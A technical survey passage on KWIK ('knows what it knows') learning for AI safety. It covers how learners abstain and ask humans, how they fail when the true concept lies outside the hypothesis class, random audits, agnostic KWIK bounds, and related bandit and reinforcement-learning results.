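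Active learning is closer to KWIK. An active learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and asks a person to label examples that would rule some of them out, such as a US tank on a sunny day. Guarantees for active learning usually require either a very simple hypothesis class or test examples drawn independently from a distribution that the learner could access during training. The second condition fails if the Soviets learn about the classifier and start disguising their tanks as American ones. Spammers already do something similar when they rewrite messages to get past filters.

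Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels rather than a single label. For an ambiguous picture, the set might contain both "US" and "Soviet". The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label a chosen percentage of the time, say 95%, if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Taylor and colleagues consider this assumption only slightly weaker than assuming independent draws from one distribution.

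They also consider 95% too low when a single error could be highly undesirable. At that rate, about 500 of every 10,000 sets would omit the correct label. The guarantee also doesn't limit where the errors fall. If bright pictures of US tanks made up 2% of the inputs, the method could get every one of them wrong and still be right 95% of the time. Raising the percentage would make errors rarer, but any figure below 100% still permits some.

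KWIK doesn't require the test data to resemble the training data, so disguised tanks would not invalidate the guarantee as long as the rule connecting pictures to labels stayed the same. The learner asks only finitely many questions and, under the right conditions, makes no critical errors.

### Predicting human answers with 100 experts

The same approach could apply to a system that predicts a person's answers to yes-or-no questions. Suppose the system has 100 experts, programs that each estimate the probability of a "yes". For each question, it compares the estimates of the experts that have done well so far.

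If the experts' estimates all lie within ε of each other, the system outputs one of them. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, asks the person, and then rewards or penalizes each expert according to the probability it gave. Over time, every expert either predicts well or accumulates enough penalties that the system stops relying on it.

The guarantee requires one of the 100 experts to make efficient predictions, meaning that the learner has no systematic way to improve on them. This is a weaker requirement than knowing every answer in advance, but the designer still has to include such an expert.

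If the system chose its own questions, as an active learner does, it might pick the ones it found most ambiguous, which can be strange rather than informative.

### The limits its proponents acknowledged

Taylor and colleagues note that efficient KWIK algorithms were known only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets and low-dimensional linear functions. They suggest extending KWIK to neural networks, but expect this to require different statistical assumptions. Later work supports that expectation. As the previous section explained, even learning a single ReLU unit can require a KWIK learner to answer ⊥ exponentially many times.

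They also call realizability a strong assumption. In their setting, it requires one hypothesis that always gives a well-calibrated probability for how a person would classify the image. Ideally, they write, a learner would notice when the world contains patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well, and flag its predictions accordingly. They mention agnostic KWIK learning as a partial remedy, but it has the severe drawback that it may need exponentially many labels even for linear classes.

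MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) is the written version of a talk in which Jessica Taylor, the agenda's first author, explained these ideas to a general audience. One of Taylor's examples is a classifier trained on pictures of house cats and dogs. People know that wild cats are cats, but the classifier may be unable to infer this from its training set.

Taylor illustrates KWIK with four positive and four negative points on a plane. Several models fit all eight points but disagree about a new one, so the learner asks a person to label it. The guarantee Taylor describes for linear classes applies to probability outputs, because deterministic learners have no finite KWIK bound for yes-or-no linear classifiers.

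On realizability, Taylor says the actual universe won't be in the hypothesis class, because hypotheses "need to fit in your head". A learner has limited memory and computing power, so its hypotheses must be far simpler than the world they describe. By the time of the talk, Taylor was exploring a Bayesian alternative with a weaker assumption.

### The same aim in recent work

More recent AI safety research has continued to pursue KWIK's aim, often with different tools. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) cites the original KWIK paper only briefly, as one of several theoretical works on agents that act cautiously when uncertain. The paper's agent can ask a mentor what to do.

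Suppose an agent must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If nothing it has observed distinguishes them, it needs a mentor, because a wrong choice is permanent and it can't find out by experimenting. One proposed agent asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has experienced, and assumes that what it has learned carries over to similar situations. The number of questions grows more slowly than the number of time steps, so the agent asks less and less often. A KWIK bound is stricter because it limits the total number of questions however long the run lasts.

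*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) also treats unfamiliarity as a warning sign. Its algorithm assigns negative value to novelty, and the paper argues that an agent in a fully general environment needs some external guidance because it can't guarantee safety on its own.

*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, doesn't mention KWIK but raises many of the same issues. It notes that online training limits only the average error, so individual errors could still occur. This is close to the 2016 objection to conformal prediction. The agenda also asks how agents could decline unsafe or low-confidence tasks while their overseers still learn as much as possible. In KWIK, abstaining doesn't conflict with learning because every ⊥ produces a label, but in the methods the agenda discusses, when an agent abstains, the training process loses its responses to difficult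 inputs.

The agenda suggests extending ambiguous online learning to deep networks. In this framework, which Kosoy introduced in 2025, a learner can predict several labels at once. According to the agenda, some questions have no known prior work, including whether an algorithm can keep its regret growing more slowly than time when the environment contains irreversible traps and may lie outside the hypothesis class. The agenda proposes password-guessing games as a test.

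## What fails when the true concept is outside the class

Taylor and colleagues expected real systems to face concepts that their designers had left out of the hypothesis class. For these concepts, the KWIK definition still limits how often the learner asks, but not its errors.

No algorithm that limits its ⊥ answers can avoid wrong predictions for arbitrary targets. Suppose the labels are yes or no, the inputs never repeat, and a deterministic learner may answer ⊥ at most B times. Since the learner sees no labels after its predictions, the environment can compute each prediction in advance and use a target that gives the opposite label. Every prediction is then wrong, and the learner receives no evidence of its errors. A learner that guessed at random would still be wrong about half the time.

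Few real targets are that hostile, but a target that differs only slightly from a hypothesis can also cause lasting errors.

### A rule with an exception

The learner in the tank example considers only two hypotheses, that the label depends on tank type or that it depends on brightness. Suppose armies sometimes capture each other's tanks, and the user wants each tank labeled by the army that currently operates it. That army also built the tank in 999 cases out of 1,000. Neither hypothesis makes an exception for captured tanks, so the target is outside the class, even though the tank-type hypothesis is right 99.9% of the time.

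The training data again contain only bright pictures of Soviet tanks and dark pictures of US tanks. The learner then receives three new pictures:

| Picture | Tank-type hypothesis | Brightness hypothesis | Learner's response | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tank, bright | US | Soviet | ⊥ | US |
| Soviet tank, dark, captured by the US | Soviet | Already ruled out | Soviet | US |
| US tank, dark, captured by the Soviets | US | Already ruled out | US | Soviet |

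The label for the first picture rules out brightness. Only one hypothesis remains, so there can be no more disagreement, and the learner never again answers ⊥ or receives a label. It misclassifies every captured tank from then on, and after a million pictures it has no more information about its accuracy than it had after the first.

While the learner still had two hypotheses, it had some protection against wrong answers. If it saw a bright picture of a US tank that the Soviets had captured, the brightness hypothesis would give the correct label, "Soviet", though for the wrong reason. The other hypothesis would disagree, so the learner would ask for the label. When all the remaining hypotheses agree on an input, their answer is correct if at least one of them is right about that input. But each ⊥ removes hypotheses, so fewer are left to disagree with a wrong answer.

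The order of the pictures also matters. If the bright picture of the captured US tank arrives first, the learner answers ⊥ and observes the label "Soviet". This one exceptional label makes it rule out the tank-type hypothesis, which has an error rate of 0.1%, and classify every later picture by brightness. If lighting has nothing to do with tank type in the new pictures, the learner gets about half of the ordinary tanks wrong.

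### Why a yes-or-no learner can't detect the missing target

The enumeration algorithm includes a test for this problem. If no hypotheses remain in the version space, Li and colleagues note, the target can't have been in the class. But when labels are yes or no and the learner sees only those it asks for, the version space never becomes empty:

1. The version space starts with at least one hypothesis.
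2. The algorithm removes hypotheses only after answering ⊥, which it does only when at least two of those remaining disagree.
3. One of these two says "yes" and the other says "no". Whichever label the learner observes, it agrees with one of them, and that hypothesis stays.

The test therefore never detects a missing target, whatever the target is and however long the run lasts.

No other test on the same data can distinguish a run full of errors from one with none. Any hypothesis h that remains at the end of a run agrees with every label the learner observed. It also agrees with every prediction, because the learner predicted only when all the remaining hypotheses agreed. If h had been the target and the inputs had been the same, the learner would have given the same answers, observed the same labels and made no errors.

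This argument also gives a tighter limit on the number of ⊥ answers. Every run looks like one with a target in the class, so enumeration answers ⊥ at most K(H) times even when the target is outside the class, where K(H) is the dimension described earlier.

A label can reveal that the true concept is outside the class only if it contradicts all the remaining hypotheses. With yes-or-no labels, this requires an input on which those hypotheses agree, and KWIK provides no labels for such inputs. A training set might include them. If the original pictures had included a captured Soviet tank on a bright day, labeled "US", that label would have contradicted both hypotheses before the learner made any predictions.

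The test can work with more than two possible outputs. Suppose the user also accepts the label "British", and a bright picture shows a US tank operated by British forces. One hypothesis predicts "US" and the other predicts "Soviet", so the label "British" rules out both.

Real-valued outputs give the learner more opportunities of this kind. If two inputs in the distance example are 10 units apart and their labels are 2 and 3, circles with those radii around the inputs don't meet, so no point fits both labels. But if the labels are 6 and 7, the circles meet, and the learner needs more evidence to discover that the outputs aren't distances from a fixed point.

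Noiseless linear regression never encounters such a contradiction, even though its outputs are real numbers. The algorithm requests labels only for inputs that are linearly independent of those it has already requested labels for, and every set of labels for linearly independent inputs has a weight vector that fits it.

Even a learner that detects that the target is outside the class has no good response within the KWIK framework. It can't answer ⊥ from then on, because the limit on ⊥ still applies. It would need some other way to signal to its operators that the class is wrong.

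### How linear regression magnifies small errors

The tank-type hypothesis was wrong about a few inputs and exactly right about the rest. A hypothesis can also be slightly wrong about every input, and linear regression can magnify these small errors into larger prediction errors.

Suppose the correct output is always between −0.01 and 0.01. The linear function that is zero everywhere is then never wrong by more than 0.01. A learner first receives the input (1, 0) and observes −0.01. It then receives (1, 0.1) and observes 0.01. These inputs are linearly independent, so the learner can now write any other input as a combination of them. For the input (0, 1), the combination is

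(0, 1) = 10 × (1, 0.1) − 10 × (1, 0).

The learner applies the same coefficients to the labels and predicts 10 × 0.01 − 10 × (−0.01) = 0.2. If the correct output is −0.01, the prediction is off by 0.21, 21 times the largest error of the zero function. The class contains a good hypothesis, but the learner chooses a much worse one because it fits the two labels exactly.

In general, suppose some linear function is within D of the target on every input, and the learner writes a new input as a combination of earlier ones with coefficients a₁, …, aₘ. The error of its prediction can be as large as

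D × (1 + |a₁| + … + |aₘ|).

If the second input had been (1, s), the coefficients for (0, 1) would have been 1/s and −1/s, and the error could have reached D × (1 + 2/s). With D = 0.01 and s = 0.001, that is 20.01. The environment chooses the inputs, so it can make the error arbitrarily large by shrinking s.

Collecting more labels doesn't help as it does with noise. If the labels in this example had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, averaging 100 observations of each of the two inputs would reduce the standard deviation of the noise in the prediction for (0, 1) to about 0.014. But when the target departs from a linear function, every observation of the same input contains the same departure, so averaging doesn't remove it. Learners designed for this kind of error, such as those in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, need a different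 definition of success.

### Noisy labels and combined learners

With noisy labels, a learner can keep a score for each hypothesis and eliminate those that do badly, as the noisy union algorithm does for whole learners.

Suppose the true probability of a "yes" is p and a hypothesis predicts q. Its expected squared error is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term comes from the randomness of the label and is the same for every hypothesis. For a correct hypothesis, the first term is zero on every input, so its expected error is the lowest possible whichever inputs the environment chooses. A learner that collects enough observations is therefore unlikely to eliminate a correct hypothesis.

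If no hypothesis is correct, the ranking of hypotheses can depend on the inputs. For example, suppose two experts predict a person's answers to questions about medicine and law. One is accurate about medicine and off by 0.5 about law, and the other is the reverse. If the early questions are all about law, the learner eliminates the medical expert. When medical questions arrive, it uses the legal expert's predictions, which are off by 0.5, and has no other expert left to compare them with.

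The union algorithm for noise-free labels can fail even when every label it receives fits one of its learners. In the earlier example, it received the labels 2, 4 and 3 for the inputs 2, 8 and 1, and inferred that the output was the distance from the point 4. Suppose the labels came from a sensor that measures the distance from 4 but can't register more than 4 units. All three labels would be unchanged. For the input 20, however, the algorithm would predict 16, while the sensor would read 4. The error grows without limit as the inputs move farther from 4, and the algorithm never requests another label.

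A designer could add a class for sensors with a limited range. Each extra class is another chance to include the target, or at least to detect a disagreement, but it raises the limit on ⊥ answers by the new learner's own bound plus one. The designer also has to think of each class in advance.

### Confident errors in reinforcement learning

KWIK-Rmax explores by assigning the highest possible value to anything its learner can't predict. When the learner makes a wrong prediction instead of outputting ⊥, the agent plans with that prediction and may not explore.

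A change to the navigation task shows this. Suppose an edge with the vector [0, 0, 1] costs 1, an edge with the vector [0, 1, 1] is free because of a discount, and the other edges cost the same as before. The top path now costs 14, the middle path 13, and the bottom path 12.

As before, the agent takes the middle path first, and its learner infers that [0, 1, 1] must cost 2, which would make the bottom path cost 14. The top path contains an edge of unknown cost, so the agent optimistically tries that path and finds that it costs 14. The learner now treats every cost as predictable, so the agent takes the middle path, at a cost of 13, on every later trip. It never tries the bottom path, which actually costs 12.

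When costs aren't weighted sums, the KWIK agent can keep choosing a worse path forever, much as the ordinary regression agent did in the original task. The number of poor choices is then no longer limited.

An acting agent gets some feedback that a classifier doesn't, because it observes the cost of every edge it crosses, even when it was already sure of that cost. If it underestimates an edge's cost, it may cross that edge and find that its prediction was wrong. A standard KWIK learner uses only the observations that follow a ⊥, but a designer could easily have it check its other predictions against the observed costs. This check would not catch the error in the example, because the agent overestimated the cost of [0, 1, 1] and avoided it. Similarly, a bank that refuses someone a loan doesn't observe whether that person would have repaid it.

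### Checking predictions at random

The most obvious repair is to check some of the learner's confident predictions. Suppose a person checks a random 1% of the tank classifier's predictions, and captured tanks give the classifier an error rate of 0.1%. The chance that any one prediction is both wrong and checked is 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, so on average the person finds the first error after about 100,000 predictions. By then, the person has checked about 1,000 pictures and the classifier has made about 100 errors. There is a 5% chance that finding the first error takes more than about 300,000 predictions, by which time the classifier has made about 300 errors.

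If the person audits a share q of predictions, the average number of errors up to and including the first one discovered is 1/q. Rarer errors take longer to accumulate but don't change this average. The same limit applies when an adversary chooses the inputs, as long as it can't tell in advance which predictions the person will audit. The table applies this to a million predictions, assuming that enough errors occur for an audit to find one.

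| Share audited | Audits per million predictions | Average errors up to the first discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 10 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A learner that relies on audits meets neither of the original KWIK requirements, because it makes errors before anyone notices and needs more labels for as long as it runs. An average of 100 errors is far too many for a system in which one mistake could be catastrophic. Auditing every prediction would prevent these errors, but then the learner would save its operators no work.

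The audits can't safely end, either, because the inputs in KWIK may change at any time. Captured tanks could start to appear the day after the last audit. If the inputs came from a fixed distribution instead, 3,000 audits without an error would justify 95% confidence that the error rate was below 0.1%.

PAC learning does assume a fixed distribution, which makes a finite check possible. *Evaluating Bias During Pac-Learning* describes a technique for detecting an incorrect "bias", meaning a learner's restrictions on the concepts it considers. A PAC algorithm guarantees an accurate result if its bias is correct, so if a test shows that the result is less accurate than promised, the bias is probably wrong. Adding this test can turn any reasonable PAC algorithm into one that either returns an accurate concept or reports a bad bias, with whatever reliability the designer chooses. Passing the test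 doesn't show that the target is in the class, since a class without the target may still contain a concept that is accurate enough.

A learner can find an error without having a way to correct it. When an audit shows that a captured Soviet tank should have the label "US", that label contradicts the only remaining hypothesis and empties the version space, which shows that the class doesn't contain the true concept. A person could then add a hypothesis about captured tanks, or keep using tank type because it is right 99.9% of the time. Enumeration doesn't allow the second option, because it discards any hypothesis that contradicts a label.

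### What learners can guarantee with limited feedback

*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a setting much like KWIK without realizability. The learner receives a label only when it abstains, and an adversary can choose the data in response to its behaviour. The paper compares the learner with the competitor that abstains least often among those that make no mistakes. In the tank example, such a competitor might classify ordinary tanks by type and abstain on captured ones. Abstaining can therefore be the right answer for as long as captured tanks keep appearing, whereas in KWIK it is only a temporary step towards learning the target.

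Over T rounds, their algorithms make at most about T^μ mistakes and abstain about T^(1−μ) more times than this competitor, ignoring logarithmic factors. The designer can choose any μ above 0 and up to 1. For a million rounds, the limits are about 100 mistakes and 10,000 extra abstentions when μ is 1/3, and about 1,000 of each when μ is 1/2. These are the same trade-offs as in the table of random audits. Gangrade and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on how these numbers depend on T, so choosing questions better can't remove the trade-off in the worst case.

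Other methods accept mistakes and try to limit regret, the difference between the learner's total loss and that of the best available expert. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro et al., 2023) presents forecasters for yes-or-no prediction that request labels in only some rounds, yet keep the best possible worst-case regret guarantees whether or not any expert is perfect. If one expert is strictly better than the others on average, the number of labels grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so a million rounds would require on the order of 1,000 labels. But a learner with low regret can still make many errors if the best expert also makes them.

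Jessica Taylor and Ryan Carey worked on a related method that looks for systematic errors in the learner's predictions. *Online Learning 1*, a post about "bias-detecting online learners", describes the method, and MIRI cites it as later work on ambiguity identification. Each expert in this method proposes a correction to the learner's upcoming prediction, such as a higher estimate whenever a picture shows a captured tank.

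The learner gives each expert a weight and looks for a prediction that equals the weighted average of the experts' corrected versions of it. Suppose one expert always moves a probability halfway towards 1 and another moves it halfway towards 0. If their weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the learner predicts 0.7. The experts would correct this to 0.85 and 0.35, which have a weighted average of 0.7. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a prediction exists if the corrections are continuous and the set of possible predictions is closed, bounded and convex.

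After predicting, the learner sees what its loss would have been under each expert's correction and gives more weight to the experts whose corrections would have helped. With a standard update rule, its regret against any one expert grows no faster than about the square root of the number of rounds, so the average benefit of following any single correction shrinks towards zero or below. If raising the estimate for captured tanks would keep improving the predictions by a fixed average amount, the learner must eventually adjust for this.

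None of the experts has to be correct, so the method avoids the realizability assumption. But it can detect only the biases that some expert's correction would reduce, and the unchanged prediction can be very hard to compute. One commenter notes that even approximate versions of this problem are PPAD-hard in general, so they probably have no efficient algorithm. Blum and Mansour had introduced a similar method in 2007 with linear corrections, for which the computation is easy.

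The method also needs feedback after every prediction, but a KWIK learner gets none when it predicts. If a person audited a random 1% of predictions, the learner could multiply each observed loss by 100 to get an unbiased estimate of the total loss. The scaled losses would vary much more than the true losses, and the usual bound on regret would become roughly ten times as large.

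## Agnostic KWIK learning with a bounded approximation error

A designer who can't write down the exact target may still know roughly how far it could be from the nearest hypothesis. For example, a sensor that rounds distances to the nearest whole unit is never off by more than half a unit. Szita and Szepesvári's *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* presents a version of KWIK that uses this kind of knowledge.

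Agnostic KWIK learning replaces realizability with the weaker assumption that some hypothesis in the class is within a distance D, the approximation error, of the target on every input. It also relaxes the required accuracy of predictions from ε to a fixed multiple of D, plus ε. The rest of the protocol stays the same. When D is zero, this is ordinary KWIK learning.

The change is equivalent to enlarging the class H of candidate functions to include every function that stays within D of some member of H. The designer must still assume that the target belongs to this larger class. The larger class is much richer than H because its members can differ from the original functions in any pattern, as long as the difference never exceeds D.

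### A learner for finite classes

For a finite class and labels without noise, a small change to the enumeration algorithm is enough. The learner again stores the hypotheses that it hasn't ruled out, and for each input x it does the following:

1. It computes the output that every remaining hypothesis gives for x.
2. If the highest and lowest outputs differ by at most 2D, it predicts the midpoint between them.
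3. If they differ by more than 2D, it answers ⊥, observes the label, and deletes every hypothesis whose output is more than D away from the label.

Let h be a hypothesis that is within D of the target everywhere. No label is more than D from h's output, so the learner never deletes h. When the learner predicts a midpoint, h's output is at most D from that midpoint and the correct output is at most D from h's output, so the error is at most 2D.

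The learner answers ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times, the same limit as for enumeration. If two hypotheses' outputs differ by more than 2D, no label can be within D of both, so each ⊥ removes at least one hypothesis. Once only one hypothesis remains, no two outputs can differ, so the learner doesn't answer ⊥ again.

Suppose a beacon stands at the point 4.4 on a number line, and a sensor reports its distance from the beacon, rounded to the nearest whole number. The learner considers four possible positions for the beacon (0, 3.8, 4.4 and 10) and has no hypothesis about rounding. With D = 0.5, a run could go like this:

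| Sensor's position | Distance if beacon is at 0 | At 3.8 | At 4.4 | At 10 | Response | Sensor's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 8 | ⊥ | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 8.2 | 7.6 | Ruled out | ⊥ | 8 |
| 6.8 | Ruled out | 3 | 2.4 | Ruled out | 2.7 | 2 (not shown to the learner) |

The last prediction is off by 0.7, which is more than D but less than 2D. The two remaining positions are 0.6 apart, so their predictions never differ by more than that and the learner never asks again. The learner doesn't find out which of the two is right, but every later prediction will be within 1 of the reading.

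### Why 2D is the limit

No learner can guarantee an error below 2D for every finite class, or even for every class of two hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis always outputs 0, the other always outputs 2D, and the inputs never repeat. Whenever the learner answers ⊥, the environment gives the label D, which is within D of both hypotheses and so rules out neither.

If the learner eventually makes a prediction, the correct output for that input could be as low as −D, which is within D of the lower hypothesis, or as high as 3D, which is within D of the upper one. These two values are 4D apart, so any prediction is at least 2D away from one of them. A learner required to keep its error below 2D would have to answer ⊥ on every input.

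In ordinary KWIK, a designer can always choose a smaller ε if the learner can get more labels. In the agnostic setting, the approximation error puts a lower limit on ε that more labels cannot reduce. The designer can reduce this limit only by choosing a hypothesis class that better approximates the target.

### Setting D too low or too high

The learner needs a value of D before it starts. If the designer believes that the sensor is accurate to 0.1, the label 2 in the first row of the table rules out three of the four positions, including the true one, 4.4, which gives a distance of 2.4. Only 0 remains, so at the point 12 the learner predicts 12 without asking, while the sensor reads 8. It makes errors of about 4 at every point further along the line and never sees another label.

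The learner might detect the same wrong value of D if the inputs arrived in a different order. If the sensor had started at 12, its reading of 8 would have differed from all four predictions by at least 0.2. The learner would then have deleted every hypothesis, which can happen only if D is too low.

A designer could have the learner double D and start again whenever the version space becomes empty. The learner would answer ⊥ at most |H| − 1 times for each value of D it tried. But doubling wouldn't help in the run that begins at 2, because the version space never becomes empty there. Labels can show that D is too low but not that it is high enough, because the target may depart further from the class on inputs the learner hasn't asked about.

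If D is set too high, the learner may predict badly where it could have answered ⊥. With D = 5, it would never answer ⊥ in this example, since the four positions are at most 10 apart. At the point 2 it would predict 4.9, halfway between 1.8 and 8, and be off by 2.9. The guarantee would still hold, but it permits errors of up to 10. The problem is worse for yes-or-no labels coded as 1 and 0, because a single exception makes D equal to 1, and the guarantee then permits any answer.

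### Noisy labels

Knowing D also helps with a problem from the previous section. When labels are noisy and no hypothesis is exactly right, a learner that keeps scores can eliminate a good hypothesis because of which inputs come first.

The learner can avoid this by comparing hypotheses in pairs, using only inputs on which the two differ by more than 2D. Suppose h is within D of the target everywhere and another hypothesis differs from h by 2D + ε on some input. The other hypothesis is then at least D + ε from the target on that input, so its expected squared error exceeds that of h by at least (D + ε)² − D², or ε(2D + ε). Since h has the advantage on every such input, the environment can't reverse the ranking by choosing which inputs come first. The advantage shrinks with ε, so the learner needs more observations to detect it when ε is small.

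In the earlier example, one expert was accurate about medicine and off by 0.5 about law, and the other was the reverse. Here D is 0.5, so 2D is 1. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the learner would keep both experts and predict the midpoint. It would be off by 0.25 on both subjects. If it relied on one expert, it would be off by 0.5 on the other's subject.

### Linear functions can need exponentially many labels

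When the target is exactly linear and there is no noise, regression on inputs with d entries needs at most d labels. One might hope that a target within a small D of a linear function would need only slightly more.

The finite algorithm does give some limit if the designer replaces the infinite class with a finite set of representatives, chosen so that every linear function is within ε/2 of one of them on all inputs. Some representative is then within D + ε/2 of the target, and running the algorithm with that value gives errors of at most 2D + ε. If the inputs and weight vectors have length at most 1, (1 + 4/ε)ᵈ representatives are enough. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁶ representatives, compared with 10 labels for an exactly linear target.

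A better algorithm might need fewer labels, but only up to a limit, because a space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular vectors. Suppose N vectors have length 1 and the dot product of any two of them is between −γ and γ, for some small γ. Let the target be 1 on one of these vectors, v, and 0 on all the others. The linear function with weight vector v outputs exactly 1 on v, because v has length 1, and at most γ in absolute value on every other vector, so the target is within γ of a linear function. The target that is 0 on every vector is too, since it is itself linear.

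The environment presents the N vectors one at a time and answers every ⊥ with the label 0. When a new vector arrives, the correct output could be 0 again, or this could be the one vector where the target is 1. Any prediction is off by at least 1/2 in one of these cases, so a learner whose errors must stay below 1/2 has to answer ⊥ on all N vectors. This is the star pattern from the discussion of the eluder dimension, in which each label rules out only one possibility. The exact linear class doesn't contain this pattern, but letting the target depart from linearity by γ enlarges the class enough to include it.

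Random vectors show how large N can be. Let each entry be 1/√d or −1/√d, depending on a coin flip. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of d random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that it is more than γ from zero to 2exp(−γ²d/2). There are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair breaks the limit is less than

N² exp(−γ²d/2).

This is at most 1 when N ≤ exp(γ²d/4), so some set of N vectors must exist. The table gives the resulting number of ⊥ answers when D = γ.

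| Entries in each input (d) | D | Labels if the target is exactly linear | Labels a learner may need if it is within D of linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 22,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.1 | 4,000 | 22,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 2,000 | 480 million |
| 4,000 | 0.2 | 4,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

With D = 0.2, the finite algorithm's accuracy, 2D + ε, is below 1/2 for any ε under 0.1. These numbers would therefore apply to any learner that had to match that accuracy. Knowing D or the list of vectors in advance would not help the learner, and its labels contain no noise.

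*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* states in its abstract that learning in the new framework is sometimes substantially slower, even for simple problems. This exponential slowdown is the drawback that Taylor and colleagues pointed out.

The construction requires D to be fairly large compared with 1/√d. For d = 1,000 and D = 0.1, the formula gives only 12 vectors, fewer than the 1,000 exactly perpendicular vectors the space already contains. A learner may therefore still be able to learn from few labels when D is small enough, or when the designer can tolerate errors many times larger than D.

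### Accepting errors that grow with the dimension

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) work out this trade-off for bandits in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*. In a bandit problem, the learner has k actions with unknown rewards and tries some of them to find one close to the best. In their version, each action has a vector of d features, and some linear function of the features is within D of every reward. Unlike a KWIK learner, a bandit learner can see all the vectors in advance and choose which to test.

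Nearly perpendicular vectors make this problem hard too. If one action has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, the learner has to try about half of the k actions on average to find the right one. Lattimore and colleagues adapt this argument from earlier work on reinforcement learning to derive a lower bound that depends on the tolerance, which is how far below the best reward the chosen action may fall.

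They then prove that a tolerance of order D√d removes the difficulty. For any set of features and any tolerance greater than 2D(1 + √(2d)), the learner needs to try at most 4d log log d + 16 actions, regardless of k, to find one whose reward is within that tolerance of the best. Their two bounds give the following figures for d = 1,000.

| Tolerance | Number of actions the learner has to try |
|---|---|
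| 2D | More than 10¹³ on average in some problems |
| 3D | More than 500,000 on average in some problems |
| 5D | More than 70 on average in some problems |
| 92D | At most about 7,750 in every problem |

The lower bound falls so quickly that it is already uninformative at a tolerance of 5D, and the upper bound applies only above 91D. For this number of features, the two results don't determine how many "I don't know" predictions are needed between these tolerances. In general, though, both results imply that this number stops being exponential once the tolerance reaches the order of D√d.

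The method relies on choosing actions whose features can be combined, using small weights, to give the features of the other actions. In the previous section, a regression learner with labels for (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) had to multiply them by −10 and 10 to predict the output for (0, 1), so its error could reach 21D. If the learner could choose two of these three inputs to test, it would pick (1, 0) and (0, 1). It could then write (1, 0.1) as (1, 0) + 0.1(0, 1), and its error would be at most 2.1D.

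Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a good choice of this kind exists for any set of features. Lattimore and colleagues use a version of the theorem that keeps the number of chosen actions small. They fit a linear function to the chosen actions' rewards by weighted least squares. Departures of up to D in these rewards change the fitted value for any action by at most D√(2d). Adding the departure of up to D in that action's own reward gives a total error of at most D(1 + √(2d)). The learner picks the action with the highest estimate. It may overestimate this action and underestimate the best one, so the tolerance is twice this bound.

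When rewards are noisy and every choice counts, the approximation error has a lasting cost. Lattimore and colleagues bound the total regret over n rounds by a constant times

√(dn log(nk)) + Dn√d log(n).

Averaged over rounds, the first term shrinks as n grows, but the other still allows a loss of order D√d per round, up to a logarithmic factor, no matter how much the learner has observed.

### The same trade-off when the environment chooses the inputs

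A KWIK learner can't choose its inputs, but it can choose which of them to ask about, and this turns out to be enough. Suppose the inputs and the weight vector of the best linear function have length at most 1. The learner keeps a matrix V, which starts as a small number λ times the identity matrix. Every time it answers ⊥ on an input x, it adds xxᵀ to V. For each new input, it computes the score

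u(x) = xᵀV⁻¹x,

which is large if x points in a direction that the labeled inputs hardly cover. If u(x) is at least 1, the learner answers ⊥. Otherwise it predicts with a least-squares fit, in which λ serves to keep the weights small.

The determinant of V limits how often the learner can ask. Each ⊥ multiplies the determinant by 1 + u(x), so it at least doubles. But inputs of length 1 can't raise it above (λ + n/d)ᵈ after n questions. Putting these facts together gives

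n ≤ d log₂(1 + n/(λd)).

For λ = 0.01, this means n is less than 10d. Each prediction is within D(1 + √n) + √λ of the correct output, by the same steps that Lattimore and colleagues use for their fitted values. With d = 1,000, the learner outputs ⊥ at most 10,000 times in a run of any length, and its errors stay below 101D + 0.1, which is about 0.2 if D is 0.001.

This learner avoids the error in the earlier two-dimensional example. After it has labels for (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), the score of (0, 1) is about 67, far above 1, so the learner requests the label. Ordinary noiseless regression made a prediction at that point because it didn't check the size of the coefficients.

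If D is 0.2, the limit on errors rises to about 20. A target within 0.2 of a linear function never exceeds 1.2 in absolute value here, so always predicting 0 would guarantee a smaller error. A designer with a thousand features and an approximation error of 0.2 can therefore choose between a useless guarantee and one that may require tens of thousands of labels, a number that grows exponentially with the number of features.

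### What carries over to reinforcement learning

An efficient KWIK learner gives an efficient reinforcement learning agent, and Szita and Szepesvári show that this still holds in the agnostic framework. However, the agent's behaviour is only approximately as good as in the original framework, because its model can be wrong wherever it makes a prediction.

In the navigation task, suppose every predicted edge cost is within 2D of the true cost and no path has more than six edges, so the prediction errors on a path add up to at most 12D. The agent assumes that edges it can't predict are free and takes the path with the lowest predicted cost. If that path contains no such edge, its true cost is at most 24D above that of the best path, because the agent may underestimate the chosen path by 12D and overestimate the best one by 12D. Any worse trip must cross an edge on which the learner answers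 ⊥, and the trip gives the learner a new label. The KWIK bound on the number of ⊥ answers therefore also limits the number of these worse trips.

This guarantee can be too weak to help. In the previous section, the edge [0, 1, 1] was free because of a discount, and the agent settled on a path that cost 13 when another cost 12. The best linear function for those edges is off by 2/3 on at least one of them, so D is 2/3 and 24D is 16. No path in the graph costs that much, so any choice of path satisfies the guarantee.

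Longer tasks magnify the approximation error further. Lattimore and colleagues study an agent with a simulator that it can start from any state. They assume that, for every policy, some linear function of d features approximates the long-run reward of each state and action to within D. Their method finds a policy whose loss is of order

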